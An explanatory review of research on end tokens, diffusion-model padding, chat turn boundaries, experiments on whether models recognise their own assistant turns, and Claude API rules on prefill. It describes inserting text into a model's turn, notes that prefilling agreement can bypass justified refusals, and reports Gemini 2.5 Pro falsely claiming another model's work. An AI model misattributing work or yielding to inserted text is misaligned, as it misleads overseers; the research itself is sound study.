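A model trained on short texts can learn to stop before it has written everything it could. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, studied this in image-captioning models. These models include a language model capable of long text, but their training captions are short, and each one ends with an end token. The researchers trained three such models further, solely to lower the probability of the end token that had closed each caption the model wrote, without showing them any longer captions to imitate.

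The captions grew longer and covered more of each image. On a set of images with detailed reference captions, those from PaliGemma, a Google model, more than doubled in length, and their score for matching the objects, attributes and relations in the references rose from 31.0 to 41.5 out of 100. The longer captions also described more things that weren't in the image. Even so, the result suggests that the models could already describe more and that the learned end token had ended their captions early.

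Banning the end token while the model writes also made PaliGemma's captions longer, but much less coherent. Their coherence, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5, dropped from 3.57 to 1.37, compared with 3.23 after the extra training. The retrained model could still end its captions, whereas a model that can't stop keeps writing after it has nothing sensible to add.

Earlier research linked the end token to the lengths a model sees in training. According to Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva, Newman and colleagues (2020) found that models trained on strings of correctly nested brackets without an end token could handle strings up to ten times longer than any in their training data. The explanation was that the end token leads a model to keep an implicit count of its position, which ties it to the lengths it saw in training. Kulikov and colleagues (2021) found that translation models gave too much probability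 to short outputs and so stopped early. Yue and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in image models trained on long captions, which often continued after covering everything relevant.

Diffusion language models have a more extreme version of this problem. An ordinary chat model writes from left to right, but a diffusion model starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in any order, usually beginning where it is most confident. The user or the software sets the row's length in advance. Training examples therefore need filler after the answer, and the developers of two open models, LLaDA and Dream, used the end token as the filler. The filler has to count in the loss, since the model must learn to fill those positions too.

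As a result, giving these models more positions to fill can make their answers shorter. Kim and colleagues asked LLaDA for a Python function that computes factorials. The model wrote the function when it had 128 positions, but with 1,024 it wrote "Sure," and filled the rest with end tokens.

*VoidPadding* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model fills the far end of the row with end tokens. Before the model has filled any positions, the probability it gives to an end token at position i is close to the share of training answers with at most i − 1 tokens, which would already have ended by then. Beyond the median answer length, that share is more than one half, so the model chooses end tokens for those positions.

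In the second step, the end tokens spread to the left. Once they fill every position from r onwards, the probability of an end token at an earlier position i becomes F(i − 1)/F(r − 1). If r is at the median, the model chooses the end token wherever F(i − 1) is above about one quarter. Repeating the step lowers the threshold to one eighth, and so on towards the start of the answer. This calculation assumes that the model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, which no real model does. Liu and colleagues tested the idea on one prompt by preventing the model from using the end tokens already in place as context. The first end tokens still appeared at the far end, but they no longer spread, and the model gave the correct answer.

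They also banned the end token altogether in LLaDA. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 28.43% to 70.66%, counting only the model's first answer. The model could evidently solve many more problems than it had seemed to, but without a way to stop, it often repeated its reasoning and answer.

In a left-to-right model, padding can't spread backwards like this, because no position can use later tokens as context.

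The remedy is to give the end token only one job. Kim and colleagues put a single end token after each answer and filled the remaining positions with a repeating cycle of seven different padding tokens. They trained two copies of LLaDA's base model on the same 500,000 examples, changing only the padding, and tested them with 1,024 positions:

| | End token as padding | Seven padding tokens |
|---|---|---|
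| Accuracy on MATH (competition problems) | 0.9% | 34.3% |
| Average length of answers on MATH, in tokens | 1.4 | 285.7 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 40.2% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy on HumanEval (programming) | 20.7% | 40.2% |

The researchers used random samples of somewhat more than 100 problems for the two mathematics benchmarks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. The two copies did about equally well on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is only a few tokens long.

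Replacing the end token with a single padding token gave only 15.9% accuracy on GSM8K, because the model still assigned very high confidence to the padding and filled it in first. Liu and colleagues also use a single padding token, but they block the model from choosing it during generation. On Dream, their method scored about 7 points higher than the seven-token cycle, averaged over four mathematics and programming benchmarks.

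*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports the same failure in another diffusion model, which works in blocks of 64 positions. The model sometimes filled a whole block with end-of-text tokens, starting from the last position. Its developers banned that token during generation and used the model's separate end-of-turn token to mark the end of the answer.

### What the boundary between turns teaches besides stopping

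Some of what people call instruction following may depend on quite simple changes to a base model, including stopping at a better point. Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, got a base model to follow instructions by adjusting its predictions with three handwritten rules. The rules slowly raised the probability of ending as the answer got longer, penalised repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts.

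The first rule has the same effect as raising h over the course of an answer in the earlier example. If h were 2% at the first sentence ending and rose by two percentage points at each one after that, about 31% of answers would run past ten sentence endings, but fewer than 1% would run past twenty. Such a rule prevents endless answers without using any information about whether the answer is complete. Since Hewitt and colleagues applied the three rules together, their main result doesn't show how much the first rule contributed.

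The boundary between an instruction and its answer also affects how the model writes. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Broken Tokens?* when they split instructions into single characters, which left the text unchanged but gave the model token combinations it had hardly ever seen. Tuned models still answered fluently, while base models produced garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear".

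The base model still understood the words. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 models to repeat words split up in this way, the base model succeeded 91% of the time and the tuned model 92%. Neither could reliably tell a split-up word from a real misspelling. The researchers suggest that both models treat the instruction as full of spelling mistakes. The base model continues the document in the same style, mistakes included, while the tuned model has learned that an answer doesn't have to resemble the instruction.

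To find out which part of the training teaches this, they fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 base model several times, changing one element each time. They scored the answers partly by the share of words that appear in a list of 10,000 common English words:

- With the normal chat template and loss mask, the score was 0.786.
- With no template, so that the answer followed the instruction directly, it fell to 0.070.
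- With the template but no real instructions, it was 0.181. For this version, the researchers split each answer in two and labelled the first part as the instruction.
- With the instruction included in the loss, the model still gave fluent answers.
- With the plain words "Question:" and "Answer:" in place of the chat template, it also gave fluent answers.

To learn to end its turn, the model needed both a visible boundary and training examples in which a different kind of text began after it. When the text on both sides came from the same answer, the template taught the model little. Ordinary labels could mark the boundary in place of reserved tokens. Masking the instruction is standard practice, but it wasn't necessary here.

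These comparisons measure the writing quality of one model with about a billion parameters. They show that it learned to begin a new kind of text after the boundary, but they don't test whether it could tell its own earlier answers from text someone else placed under the assistant label.

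## Experiments on whether a model recognises the assistant turn as its own

Chat templates mark all assistant messages alike, so a model can't use role delimiters to identify the ones it wrote, but it might be able to use their wording. Researchers have looked for signs that models do this. They measure how confident a model is as it reads its own text and other models' text, have it write the user's messages, or insert text into its turn and ask whether it wrote that text.

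Almost all of these experiments measure outputs. They can show that a model treats its own text differently from other text, but the difference may have a simple cause, such as a familiar style or a stray formatting mark.

### The simulation and enaction accounts

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, contrast two accounts of how a chat model relates to the assistant. One, the simulation account, holds that a language model can produce any of the characters in its training data and has no identity of its own. They trace this view to the writer Janus's essay *Simulators* (2022) and to *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). Citing *The persona selection model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), they describe how post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, selects one character, the Assistant. The conversation format then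 cues that character. On this account, the model has no special tie to the Assistant and predicts its words as it would predict anyone else's.

G. and Lindsey propose the enaction account, in which post-training changes this relationship. During pretraining, a model's predictions never affect its next input, because the next token always comes from a fixed text. Post-training usually trains only the assistant's outputs, and often selects them because they solve a task or please a human rather than because they are likely. When the model is in use, each token it writes also becomes part of its next input. A model trained this way might come to treat the assistant's words as its own actions. Lindsey also co-wrote *The persona selection model*, so the two accounts are working hypotheses more than rival schools.

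If the model simulates a character, the assistant role header should affect its predictions, but it shouldn't matter who wrote the text under the header, provided the text is in character. If the model instead treats the turn as its own action, it should react differently to text it wrote than to text written by someone else. It might also be more confident when it is writing, and settle on a plan before it starts.

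### Entropy on the model's own text

G. and Lindsey measure confidence with entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its prediction over possible next tokens:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ ln pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the probability the model gives to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the model is certain of the next token, H is 0. If it gives two tokens a probability of one half each, H is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally likely choices that would produce the same entropy. Researchers can measure entropy on text from any source by running the text through the model and recording its prediction at each position.

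In the first experiment, five chat models discussed 30 topics with a small Qwen model that played the user. All five had lower entropy in the assistant turns than in the user turns. In a second comparison, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages without a template, equivalent to about 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely choices. Both comparisons changed several things at once. In the conversations, for example, a different model wrote the user turns, so the role and the author changed together.

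To separate them, G. and Lindsey collected answers to 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, from Llama and four other chat models. They then ran Llama on every answer in three formats: as an assistant turn, as a user turn and without a template. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats. The assistant format lowered it further and also produced the largest gap between Llama's own answers and the others. The base version of Llama had about the same entropy on the answers regardless of which model wrote them, and the format made only a modest difference.

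G. and Lindsey had all five models read one another's answers, and each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This suggests that Llama's low entropy on its own answers isn't simply due to their being more predictable, since the other four models should then also have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers.

The effect depends on model size. Among models with about 2 billion parameters, entropy on a model's own text was about the same as on other models' text, or slightly higher. The gap grew with each size class and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters. The researchers tested only two or three models in each class, all well behind the current frontier.

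The developers of OLMo-3 32B released copies from successive stages of post-training, which allowed G. and Lindsey to see when the effect appears. The stages after the base model are:

- supervised fine-tuning
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers
- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check

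At each stage, the researchers compared the model's entropy on its own answers with its average on answers from the five other models.

| Stage | In the assistant turn | In the user turn or without a template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | almost no difference | almost no difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | lower on its own text | higher on its own text |
| After DPO | lower on its own text | lower on its own text |
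| After RLVR | gap slightly wider | gap wider, with the largest increase here |

Supervised fine-tuning made the effect depend on the assistant role, and DPO removed that dependence. This order is hard to explain with a simple version of the enaction account, because both stages train the model on examples prepared in advance, not on text it is writing at the time. G. and Lindsey call the result surprising and don't have a full explanation. They suggest that how developers select the training answers, or the fact that they train only the assistant's turns, may matter more than whether the model is writing the text as it learns. The pattern comes from one family of checkpoints, so another model's post-training might produce a different order.

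The effect also appears outside the standard assistant voice. When a system prompt told all five models to write as a pirate, or as a scientist, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. In a test of eight personas with Llama alone, entropy was lower when the persona that wrote the text matched the one reading it, and lowest when both were the default assistant. Simulating "the Assistant" in general wouldn't obviously produce these differences between models playing the same part. However, each model may have its own way of playing a pirate, and familiarity with that style could be enough to explain the differences.

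### How low surprise leads to low entropy

Part of the explanation may be a feedback loop that does not require the model to know who wrote the text. Text that a model wrote contains few high-surprise tokens, where surprise is −ln p and p is the probability the model gave the token beforehand. A run of low-surprise tokens may then make the model's next predictions more confident.

This happens even in a base model. When G. and Lindsey had base Llama continue web pages, its entropy fell as the text grew longer if they strongly favoured its most probable tokens, but stayed roughly flat if they sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

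They then tested single tokens. They took a fixed context, added one possible next token and measured how the entropy of the following prediction changed. With S for the token's surprise and H for the entropy before it, the results followed roughly a straight line:

ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

In the first term, a token more surprising than expected raises entropy and a less surprising one lowers it. The slope, a, was similar for the chat model in chat format, the chat model on web text and the base model on web text. The constant, β, was strongly negative in chat format and near zero in the other two cases. If β were −0.3, for example, entropy would fall from 1 nat to 0.7 after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The model therefore becomes more certain in chat format even without an unusually predictable token. But all the chat measurements came from the start of the answer, where the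 model goes from choosing an opening to continuing one, so the position may account for some of the drop.

G. and Lindsey also changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Pushing them towards values typical of surprising tokens raised the entropy of the output, and pushing them the other way lowered it. This shows that the model's internal measure of surprise affects its confidence.

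The result weakens the case that low entropy shows self-recognition. A model could become more certain on its own text because the text is predictable, even if it keeps no separate record of who wrote it. Post-training would make the model confident about assistant text. Its confident predictions would then produce unsurprising text, which would make its next predictions more confident. G. and Lindsey themselves suggest this loop as a possible reason why the effect appears without training on the model's own output.

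In one of their controls, they gave the same chat model conversations in the same format, but in some of them they replaced its answers with those of a small Qwen model. The activation directions that tracked surprise and entropy were almost unrelated between the two cases. This suggests that the model's activations change with the author of the assistant turns, though the style and quality of the answers changed too.

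### Plans and reports of prefill

An agent that treats a turn as its own action might decide what to say before it begins. G. and Lindsey tested this with eight vague requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." They took 50 answers to each from the tuned and base versions of Llama. On every request, the tuned model named fewer different topics than the base model, and its most common topic made up a larger share of its answers.

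The next experiment used prefills to force a topic on the model. The prefill "Haggis is" continues naturally from a request to describe haggis, but after the vague request it probably conflicts with the food the model was about to choose. For all eight subjects, the tuned model's continuation of the prefill had higher entropy with the vague request than with the specific one. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because it had not settled on a subject and the prefill narrowed the options. The prefills came from the model's own answers to the specific requests, so an unfamiliar style can't explain the difference.

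The researchers also asked the tuned model whether its response had been prefilled. In a system prompt, they told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response, and instructed it to answer the question and then give a verdict. For five of the subjects, when the prefill was short, the model reported it with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

G. and Lindsey tested what the verdict depended on by altering the model's stored information about the user's message. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, and uses them at later positions. They replaced the keys and values for the vague request with those for the matching specific request, as though the user had asked about haggis from the start, and left the answer unchanged. The probability that the model reported a prefill fell below 0.01 for four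 subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth.

The reverse change also worked. After the model chose a topic freely, the researchers swapped in the stored results for a request about something else. For all eight subjects, the swap could make the model report a prefill that had never happened, though for some subjects it had to come at the right point in the response.

The swap changed the verdict even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess it. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the stored request only when it has to report. The researchers then separated the part of the swap's effect that lay along the surprise and entropy directions from the rest. That part left the verdict unchanged, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. Explicit reports of prefill thus depend on a different mechanism from the one that links surprise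 to entropy.

This may explain a disagreement in earlier research, which G. and Lindsey summarise. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that models used as judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that predictability did not reliably indicate whether a small Llama model would claim a text as its own. If judging a text and claiming it use different mechanisms, both findings can be right.

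The model's written reasons don't reliably show how it reaches its verdict either. In a sample transcript, Llama correctly reported a prefill and explained that its first sentence was a bit more poetic than usual. But in the swap experiments, the verdict changed even though the style of the answer did not.

### Making the model write the user's turn

If a chat model simulates conversations, it should be able to write the user's turns as well as the assistant's. Researchers can test this by ending the input with a user role header instead of the usual generation prompt.

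Xu and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Magpie* to produce training data. They gave a tuned Llama 3 model only the start of a conversation, up to the user role header. The model wrote a plausible user request, which they then had it answer. The ability to write user messages therefore survives post-training, at least for the first message in a conversation.

Writing a user's reply to an answer is harder for a model. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open-weight models answer questions and then continue under a user header. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each generated user message was a genuine follow-up, one that reacted to something specific in the conversation. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers about 90% of the time.

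The main experiment set the temperature to 0, so the software always picked the most probable token. A temperature of 1 instead draws each token in proportion to its probability. These are the results for several models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family on the GSM8K mathematics problems:

| Model | Correct answers | Follow-ups at temperature 0 | Follow-ups at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
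| Qwen3.5-4B | 86.5% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 95.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% |

Accuracy rose from about 41% to 97% as model size increased, but the rate of follow-ups at temperature 0 stayed near zero. At temperature 1, follow-ups became fairly common in some models, though the rate did not rise steadily with size. The models can evidently write a user's reaction, but it is seldom the most probable continuation.

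Other tests produced exceptions. At temperature 0, Qwen3.5-9B wrote follow-ups to 13.1% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of expert science questions, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models did so for 17% to 21%. On GSM8K, however, gpt-oss-120b wrote them for only 0.1% of questions, even at temperature 1.

The models failed in different ways, which says more about roles than the follow-up rate does:

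- The Qwen3.5 models repeated the user's earlier question in 78.5% of cases, as if starting the conversation again.
- The gpt-oss models repeated or continued the assistant's answer in 70.2% of cases. In one example, gpt-oss-120b opened an analysis channel under the user header and checked whether its own answer met the formatting rules.
- GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, wrote assistant-style planning in 43% of cases and restated the answer in another 23%.

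After a user header, gpt-oss and GLM-4.7 therefore often kept writing as the assistant. Some of the gpt-oss messages on GPQA that the judge accepted as genuine follow-ups may also be the model continuing its own work. The judge accepted one gpt-oss-120b message that opened an analysis channel and carried on with a chemistry problem.

When Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the last part of each GSM8K answer, the rate of follow-ups rose from 1% to 55% for GLM-4.7 and from 0% to 24.2% for gpt-oss-120b, but stayed at 0% for Qwen3.5-27B. After one truncated answer, GLM-4.7 wrote "Complete your answer." A complete answer to a mathematics problem may leave a user with little to say, so a low rate on GSM8K doesn't necessarily mean that the model can't represent the user.

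The models write the assistant's part much better than the user's, which fits the enaction account. The usual loss mask would also produce this imbalance, because it means the model isn't trained to predict the user's words. If most training conversations also have a single exchange, the user messages the model reads are mostly opening questions, so repeating the question is a reasonable guess at what follows a user header. Shekkizhar and colleagues consider this explanation compatible with their own, since they set out to measure the effects of training.

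They also trained Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 multi-turn examples, with only the assistant's turns in the loss. The follow-up rate on IFBench, a test of instruction following, rose from 1% to 48%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. A version trained by reinforcement learning kept its accuracy, and its follow-up rate rose to 10%. Multi-turn training can thus improve the user turns a model writes even when those turns are not in the loss.

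### Training a model to be the user

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained Llama base models to predict the user's messages rather than the assistant's. They used about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and added to each a short summary of what the person wanted. They also added a token the model could use to end the conversation.

They compared the result with chat models instructed to play a user. In one test, the user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A real user wouldn't know either. The trained 8-billion-parameter model, UserLM-8b, stayed in its role in 94% of cases, while GPT-4o did so in only 39% and otherwise tried to answer the question. A stronger assistant can be worse at playing a user, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in its role in 80% of cases.

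The chat models also rarely ended conversations. UserLM-8b had an F1 score of 64 out of 100 for ending conversations at the right point, while the instructed chat models scored between 1 and 15. F1 combines the share of real endings a model found with the share of its own endings that were correct.

The choice of starting model is more informative about the two accounts. Naous and colleagues trained user models from both base models and instruction-tuned ones, and those from base models predicted real users' messages better. They conclude that base models are neutral and that developers can train them towards either role. This fits the simulation account, in which a base model can play anyone. The result also shows that assistant training does more than cue a character, because it makes a change that further training on the user's role doesn't easily reverse. Both findings could hold even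 if the model didn't treat the assistant's words as its own.

### Whether models notice inserted text

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that someone has inserted text in their turn. It measured detection and resistance. A model detects the insertion if, when asked, it correctly says that some of its earlier text isn't its own. It resists if it moves away from the position in the inserted text and back to its usual one, whether or not it mentions the insertion.

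If the inserted text were harmful, a model might reject it because of its safety training. The researchers therefore used everyday choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games. They put each question to a model in seven wordings and kept only those on which it always made the same choice, which left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5. Then they inserted text that argued for or against the model's choice, in one of three places:

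- in its reasoning, broken off in the middle of a sentence
- at the start of its answer, also broken off
- in a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice

Afterwards they asked the model whether it had written all the earlier text attributed to it, and allowed only "me" or "not me" as answers. Their main results cover eight models, all of which answered consistently enough and could continue a prefill.

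When the inserted text argued against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of insertions in its reasoning or at the start of its answer, but only 9% of complete earlier answers. It never classified its own text as inserted. Because some models may classify text as not their own more readily than others, Wang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of genuine text correctly identified. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 55% and 68%. Several other models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, detected almost no insertions.

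These figures depend heavily on how the model is questioned. Claude Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose from 72% to 96% in one comparison when it could reason before answering. Accuracy fell when the question didn't mention tampering. A warning in the system prompt raised both detection and resistance, but it also made the model abandon some genuine earlier answers. The rate rose from 1% to 12% in the condition with a complete earlier answer.

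#### Style and preference

Detection and resistance often occurred separately. In 28% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 detected text inserted at the start of its answer but went along with it. When the inserted text was a complete earlier answer, the model returned to its own preference without detecting the insertion, also in 28% of cases. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

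Wang and colleagues attribute this to detection and resistance having different causes. They had other models reword the inserted text without changing its argument. This multiplied Claude Opus 4.5's odds of detecting the insertion by 4.7, which would raise a detection rate of 10% to about 34%. Rewording had no consistent effect on resistance. Arguing against the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32 but the odds of detection by only 1.7. The two other Claude models followed the same pattern. In Gemini 3 Flash, detection depended on whether the text argued against the model's preference, not on the text's style.

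In the most direct test of the style explanation, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write the insertions itself after seeing five of its own genuine answers. Its detection rates in the three conditions fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. By contrast, it detected 93% of insertions that imitated a 17th-century pirate. It therefore seems to tell its own text from others' mainly by noticing unfamiliar wording. A model can also resist an inserted argument without recognising that someone else wrote it. For example, a model that prefers indie games is likely to drift back to them after an argument for blockbusters, whoever wrote that argument.

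A further test used moral questions and statements about topics such as seeking power. With inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected, it usually attributed the problem to the question or described the inserted text as its own mistake. For example, after an inserted answer that it was wrong to wake a niece for school, it wrote that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

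#### Formatting and other misleading cues

Some of the apparent self-recognition resulted from the test's design. The researchers couldn't prefill Claude's hidden reasoning, so they put a visible thinking tag in the answer instead. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to explain its detections in this condition, 97% of its explanations mentioned an odd structure, usually the tag.

The same problem affected longer and more realistic transcripts. Wang and colleagues loaded finished conversations into Inspect, a testing program from the UK AI Security Institute, and asked models whether they had written the assistant's part. When Inspect reloaded answers from GPT-5.2, it could add a tag containing an encoded message identifier, which the model received but which didn't appear in the transcript researchers see. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited this tag as the reason for its verdict. The tags raised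 its attribution rate, apparently the share of transcripts it disowned, from 10% to 34% on chat transcripts but lowered it from 51% to 43% on programming tasks.

Success also misled some models, which were more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the work had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6, in contrast, disowned nearly all the programming transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

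High detection rates without a control can therefore be misleading. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled 88% of transcripts in which an AI agent took seriously harmful actions as not its own, but the researchers had no comparable transcripts that it had written, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly label those the same way. It may have been reacting to the harmful behaviour rather than detecting another author. On harmless transcripts, accuracy varied more with the kind of task than it would if the models had a stable sense of authorship. With the basic question, Claude Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 80% for programming and 52% for chats, while GPT-5.2's was 41% and 74%.

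In a more controlled test, 14 models read the same 198 conversations, some with one assistant turn replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the tested models had written the original conversations, so the test measures whether a model notices a turn that doesn't fit, not whether it recognises its own writing. When the researchers asked the models only to continue the conversation, the models almost never remarked on the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

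### Where the two accounts differ

The simulation account predicts the effect of the assistant header on entropy, because the header cues a well-practised character. It also predicts that a model keeping the Assistant in character will correct an inserted opinion the Assistant doesn't hold, whoever wrote it, and will explain an odd earlier answer as the Assistant's mistake. Claude Opus 4.5 matched these predictions only in part. On moral questions and statements about power, it rejected most of the arguments inserted in its reasoning, and when it objected openly, it blamed the question or treated the text as its own mistake. On everyday choices, it went along with about half of the arguments inserted in its reasoning and most of the text inserted outside it.

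The enaction account predicts the effect of authorship, with lower entropy on the model's own text than on text from other assistants and almost no such difference in the base model. It also predicts the early choice of a topic and the rise in entropy when a prefill overrides that choice. A defender of the simulation account can explain the effect of authorship by saying that post-training teaches each model its own version of the Assistant, so the model would be recognising a character rather than an author. That is plausible, but the defender then has to give up the claim that the model has no special tie to the character it plays.

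The loss mask and single-exchange training data would make models write poor user turns even if neither account were true. The detection rates don't show which account is right, because they depend so much on style and on the wording of the question.

A better test would combine the methods of the two main studies. Wang and colleagues produced insertions that Claude Opus 4.5 almost never detected, but they didn't measure entropy. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, but the answers they used from other writers didn't imitate the model's style. Suppose the model read a close imitation that was as predictable to it as its own text. If entropy were still higher on the imitation, the difference would have to come from something other than style or surprise. If entropy were the same on both, familiarity would be enough to explain the effect.

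## How the same model behaves through an API, a chat app and a coding tool

In the experiments on prefill and user turns, researchers chose exactly what the model received, but people who use a finished product control much less of it. Someone can send Claude a question through the API, which connects a developer's software to the model, through Anthropic's chat app, or through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. All three can run the same model, but each surrounds the question with different text, some of it in the user's own turn. This section uses Claude as the main example because Anthropic publishes both its API rules and its app's system prompts.

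### What an API caller controls

By default, the API keeps no record of a conversation, so the caller supplies the full message history with every request. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude. In Anthropic's example, the developer has written both the user's "Hello, Claude" and the assistant's "Hello!" before the real question.

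The caller also writes the system prompt or leaves it out. Many current Claude models accept further system messages mid-conversation, directly after a user turn, with the same authority as the first one. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe a trial version of these messages that lasts for a single turn. After that turn, the message stays in the caller's stored list but is no longer included in the model's input.

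Anthropic's API also combines consecutive user messages into a single turn. If a developer sends a person's question as one message and a program's note as the next, the model receives both in one user turn.

The caller doesn't control the tokens, because Anthropic's server applies the template and the tokenizer. In one of Anthropic's examples, the message "Hello, Claude" counts as 12 input tokens. The text alone would normally take three or four, so the template's markers probably make up most of the count.

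Callers could once set the sampling temperature of any Claude model. Anthropic now rejects any value other than the default for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so researchers can't run these models at temperature 0.

The API also restricts changes to the history on the newest models. It returns a model's reasoning in "thinking blocks", which the caller sends back with the rest of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, the API rejects a request containing a thinking block if the caller has edited the system prompt, the tools or a message from before that block's turn. This prevents callers from keeping the model's genuine reasoning while changing what it was responding to. The rule applies only to requests that contain thinking blocks, so a caller can still invent an assistant turn in a history without them.

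### Who may prefill the assistant turn

Anthropic used to recommend prefill in its documentation. Claude 4.5 and earlier models will support it until Anthropic retires them. For all later Claude models, the API rejects prefill with an error that the conversation must end with a user message.

The stated reason, in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, is that models have become capable enough, and good enough at following instructions, that most uses of prefill no longer need it. Anthropic lists the common uses and suggests replacements:

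- To get a fixed format such as JSON, developers can use structured outputs, a feature that forces the answer to fit a given schema.
- To skip introductory phrases, they can ask for a direct answer in the system prompt. Unlike a prefill, this doesn't guarantee how the answer starts.
- To avoid unnecessary refusals, they should need only a clear request, because newer models refuse more appropriately.
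- To resume an interrupted answer, they can quote its last words in a user message and ask Claude to continue.
- To remind the model of something in a long conversation, they can put the reminder in the user turn.

A developer who uses prefill to start the model's answer with agreement can bypass justified refusals as well as unnecessary ones. That would be a good security reason to remove prefill, but the only reason Anthropic gives is that developers no longer need it.

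The last two replacements move text from the assistant's turn to the user's. For example, a model asked to resume an answer now receives a user message quoting what it wrote, though a user may not have typed that message.

Some software adds such messages automatically. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes a change to its framework for building AI agents. If a conversation ends with an assistant message and the model doesn't support prefill, the framework adds a user message at the end. Without this, the program can fail halfway through a task. A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported in a forum post titled *Bug* that Claude models worked normally for several turns and then failed with the prefill error. The user suspected that the tool had put an assistant message last. A second Antigravity user posted the full error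 in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* and couldn't tell whether the tool or the model's API had changed.

On Claude 4.6 and later, the change also prevents researchers from using Anthropic's API to repeat the two conditions in Wang and colleagues' study that inserted unfinished text. They can still insert a complete earlier answer. On older models, if a caller turns on extended thinking and prefills the answer, the API switches thinking off without returning an error. A study that compares prefilled answers with ordinary ones could then be comparing answers produced without reasoning with answers produced with it.

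People who run open-weight models can always prefill, because they control the tokens. The documentation for the LM Evaluation Harness, a program for running benchmarks, describes one setting that places chosen text directly after the assistant marker and another that turns the chat template on or off. Some of the program's tests measure how probable a given answer is, and these require an interface that accepts raw text, not just a list of messages.

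### Stop reasons and empty answers

Each response from the API includes a stop reason. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven:

| Stop reason | Why the answer ended |
|---|---|
| `end_turn` | Claude finished its turn |
| `tool_use` | Claude called a tool that the caller has to run |
| `stop_sequence` | Claude wrote a string that the caller had set as a stop sequence |
| `max_tokens` | the answer reached the caller's length limit |
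| `model_context_window_exceeded` | the conversation filled the model's context window, the most text it can process at once |
| `pause_turn` | the server reached its limit, normally ten rounds, while running tools such as web search |
| `refusal` | Claude declined to answer; safety classifiers return this value |

Only the first two stop reasons mean that the model closed its own message, while the others mean that software ended the answer. Chat app users normally don't see the stop reason. Other services have their own lists. AWS's *MessageStopEvent*, for Amazon Bedrock, includes separate values for malformed model output and malformed tool calls.

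When a response stops with `pause_turn`, the caller sends Claude's unfinished message back unchanged and adds no user message. Anthropic's example does this with Claude Opus 5.5, which does not accept prefill, so the API still lets a model continue an open assistant turn when the server interrupted it.

Claude sometimes returns an empty answer of two or three tokens with the stop reason `end_turn`, usually because it treated its turn as already complete. Anthropic gives two common causes. The developer may have sent Claude's finished answer back without adding anything, or may have added a line such as "Here's the result" after each tool result. The Claude API places tool results in messages with the role "user", and the added line makes the history show the user speaking after every tool call. Claude then follows the pattern by ending its turn.

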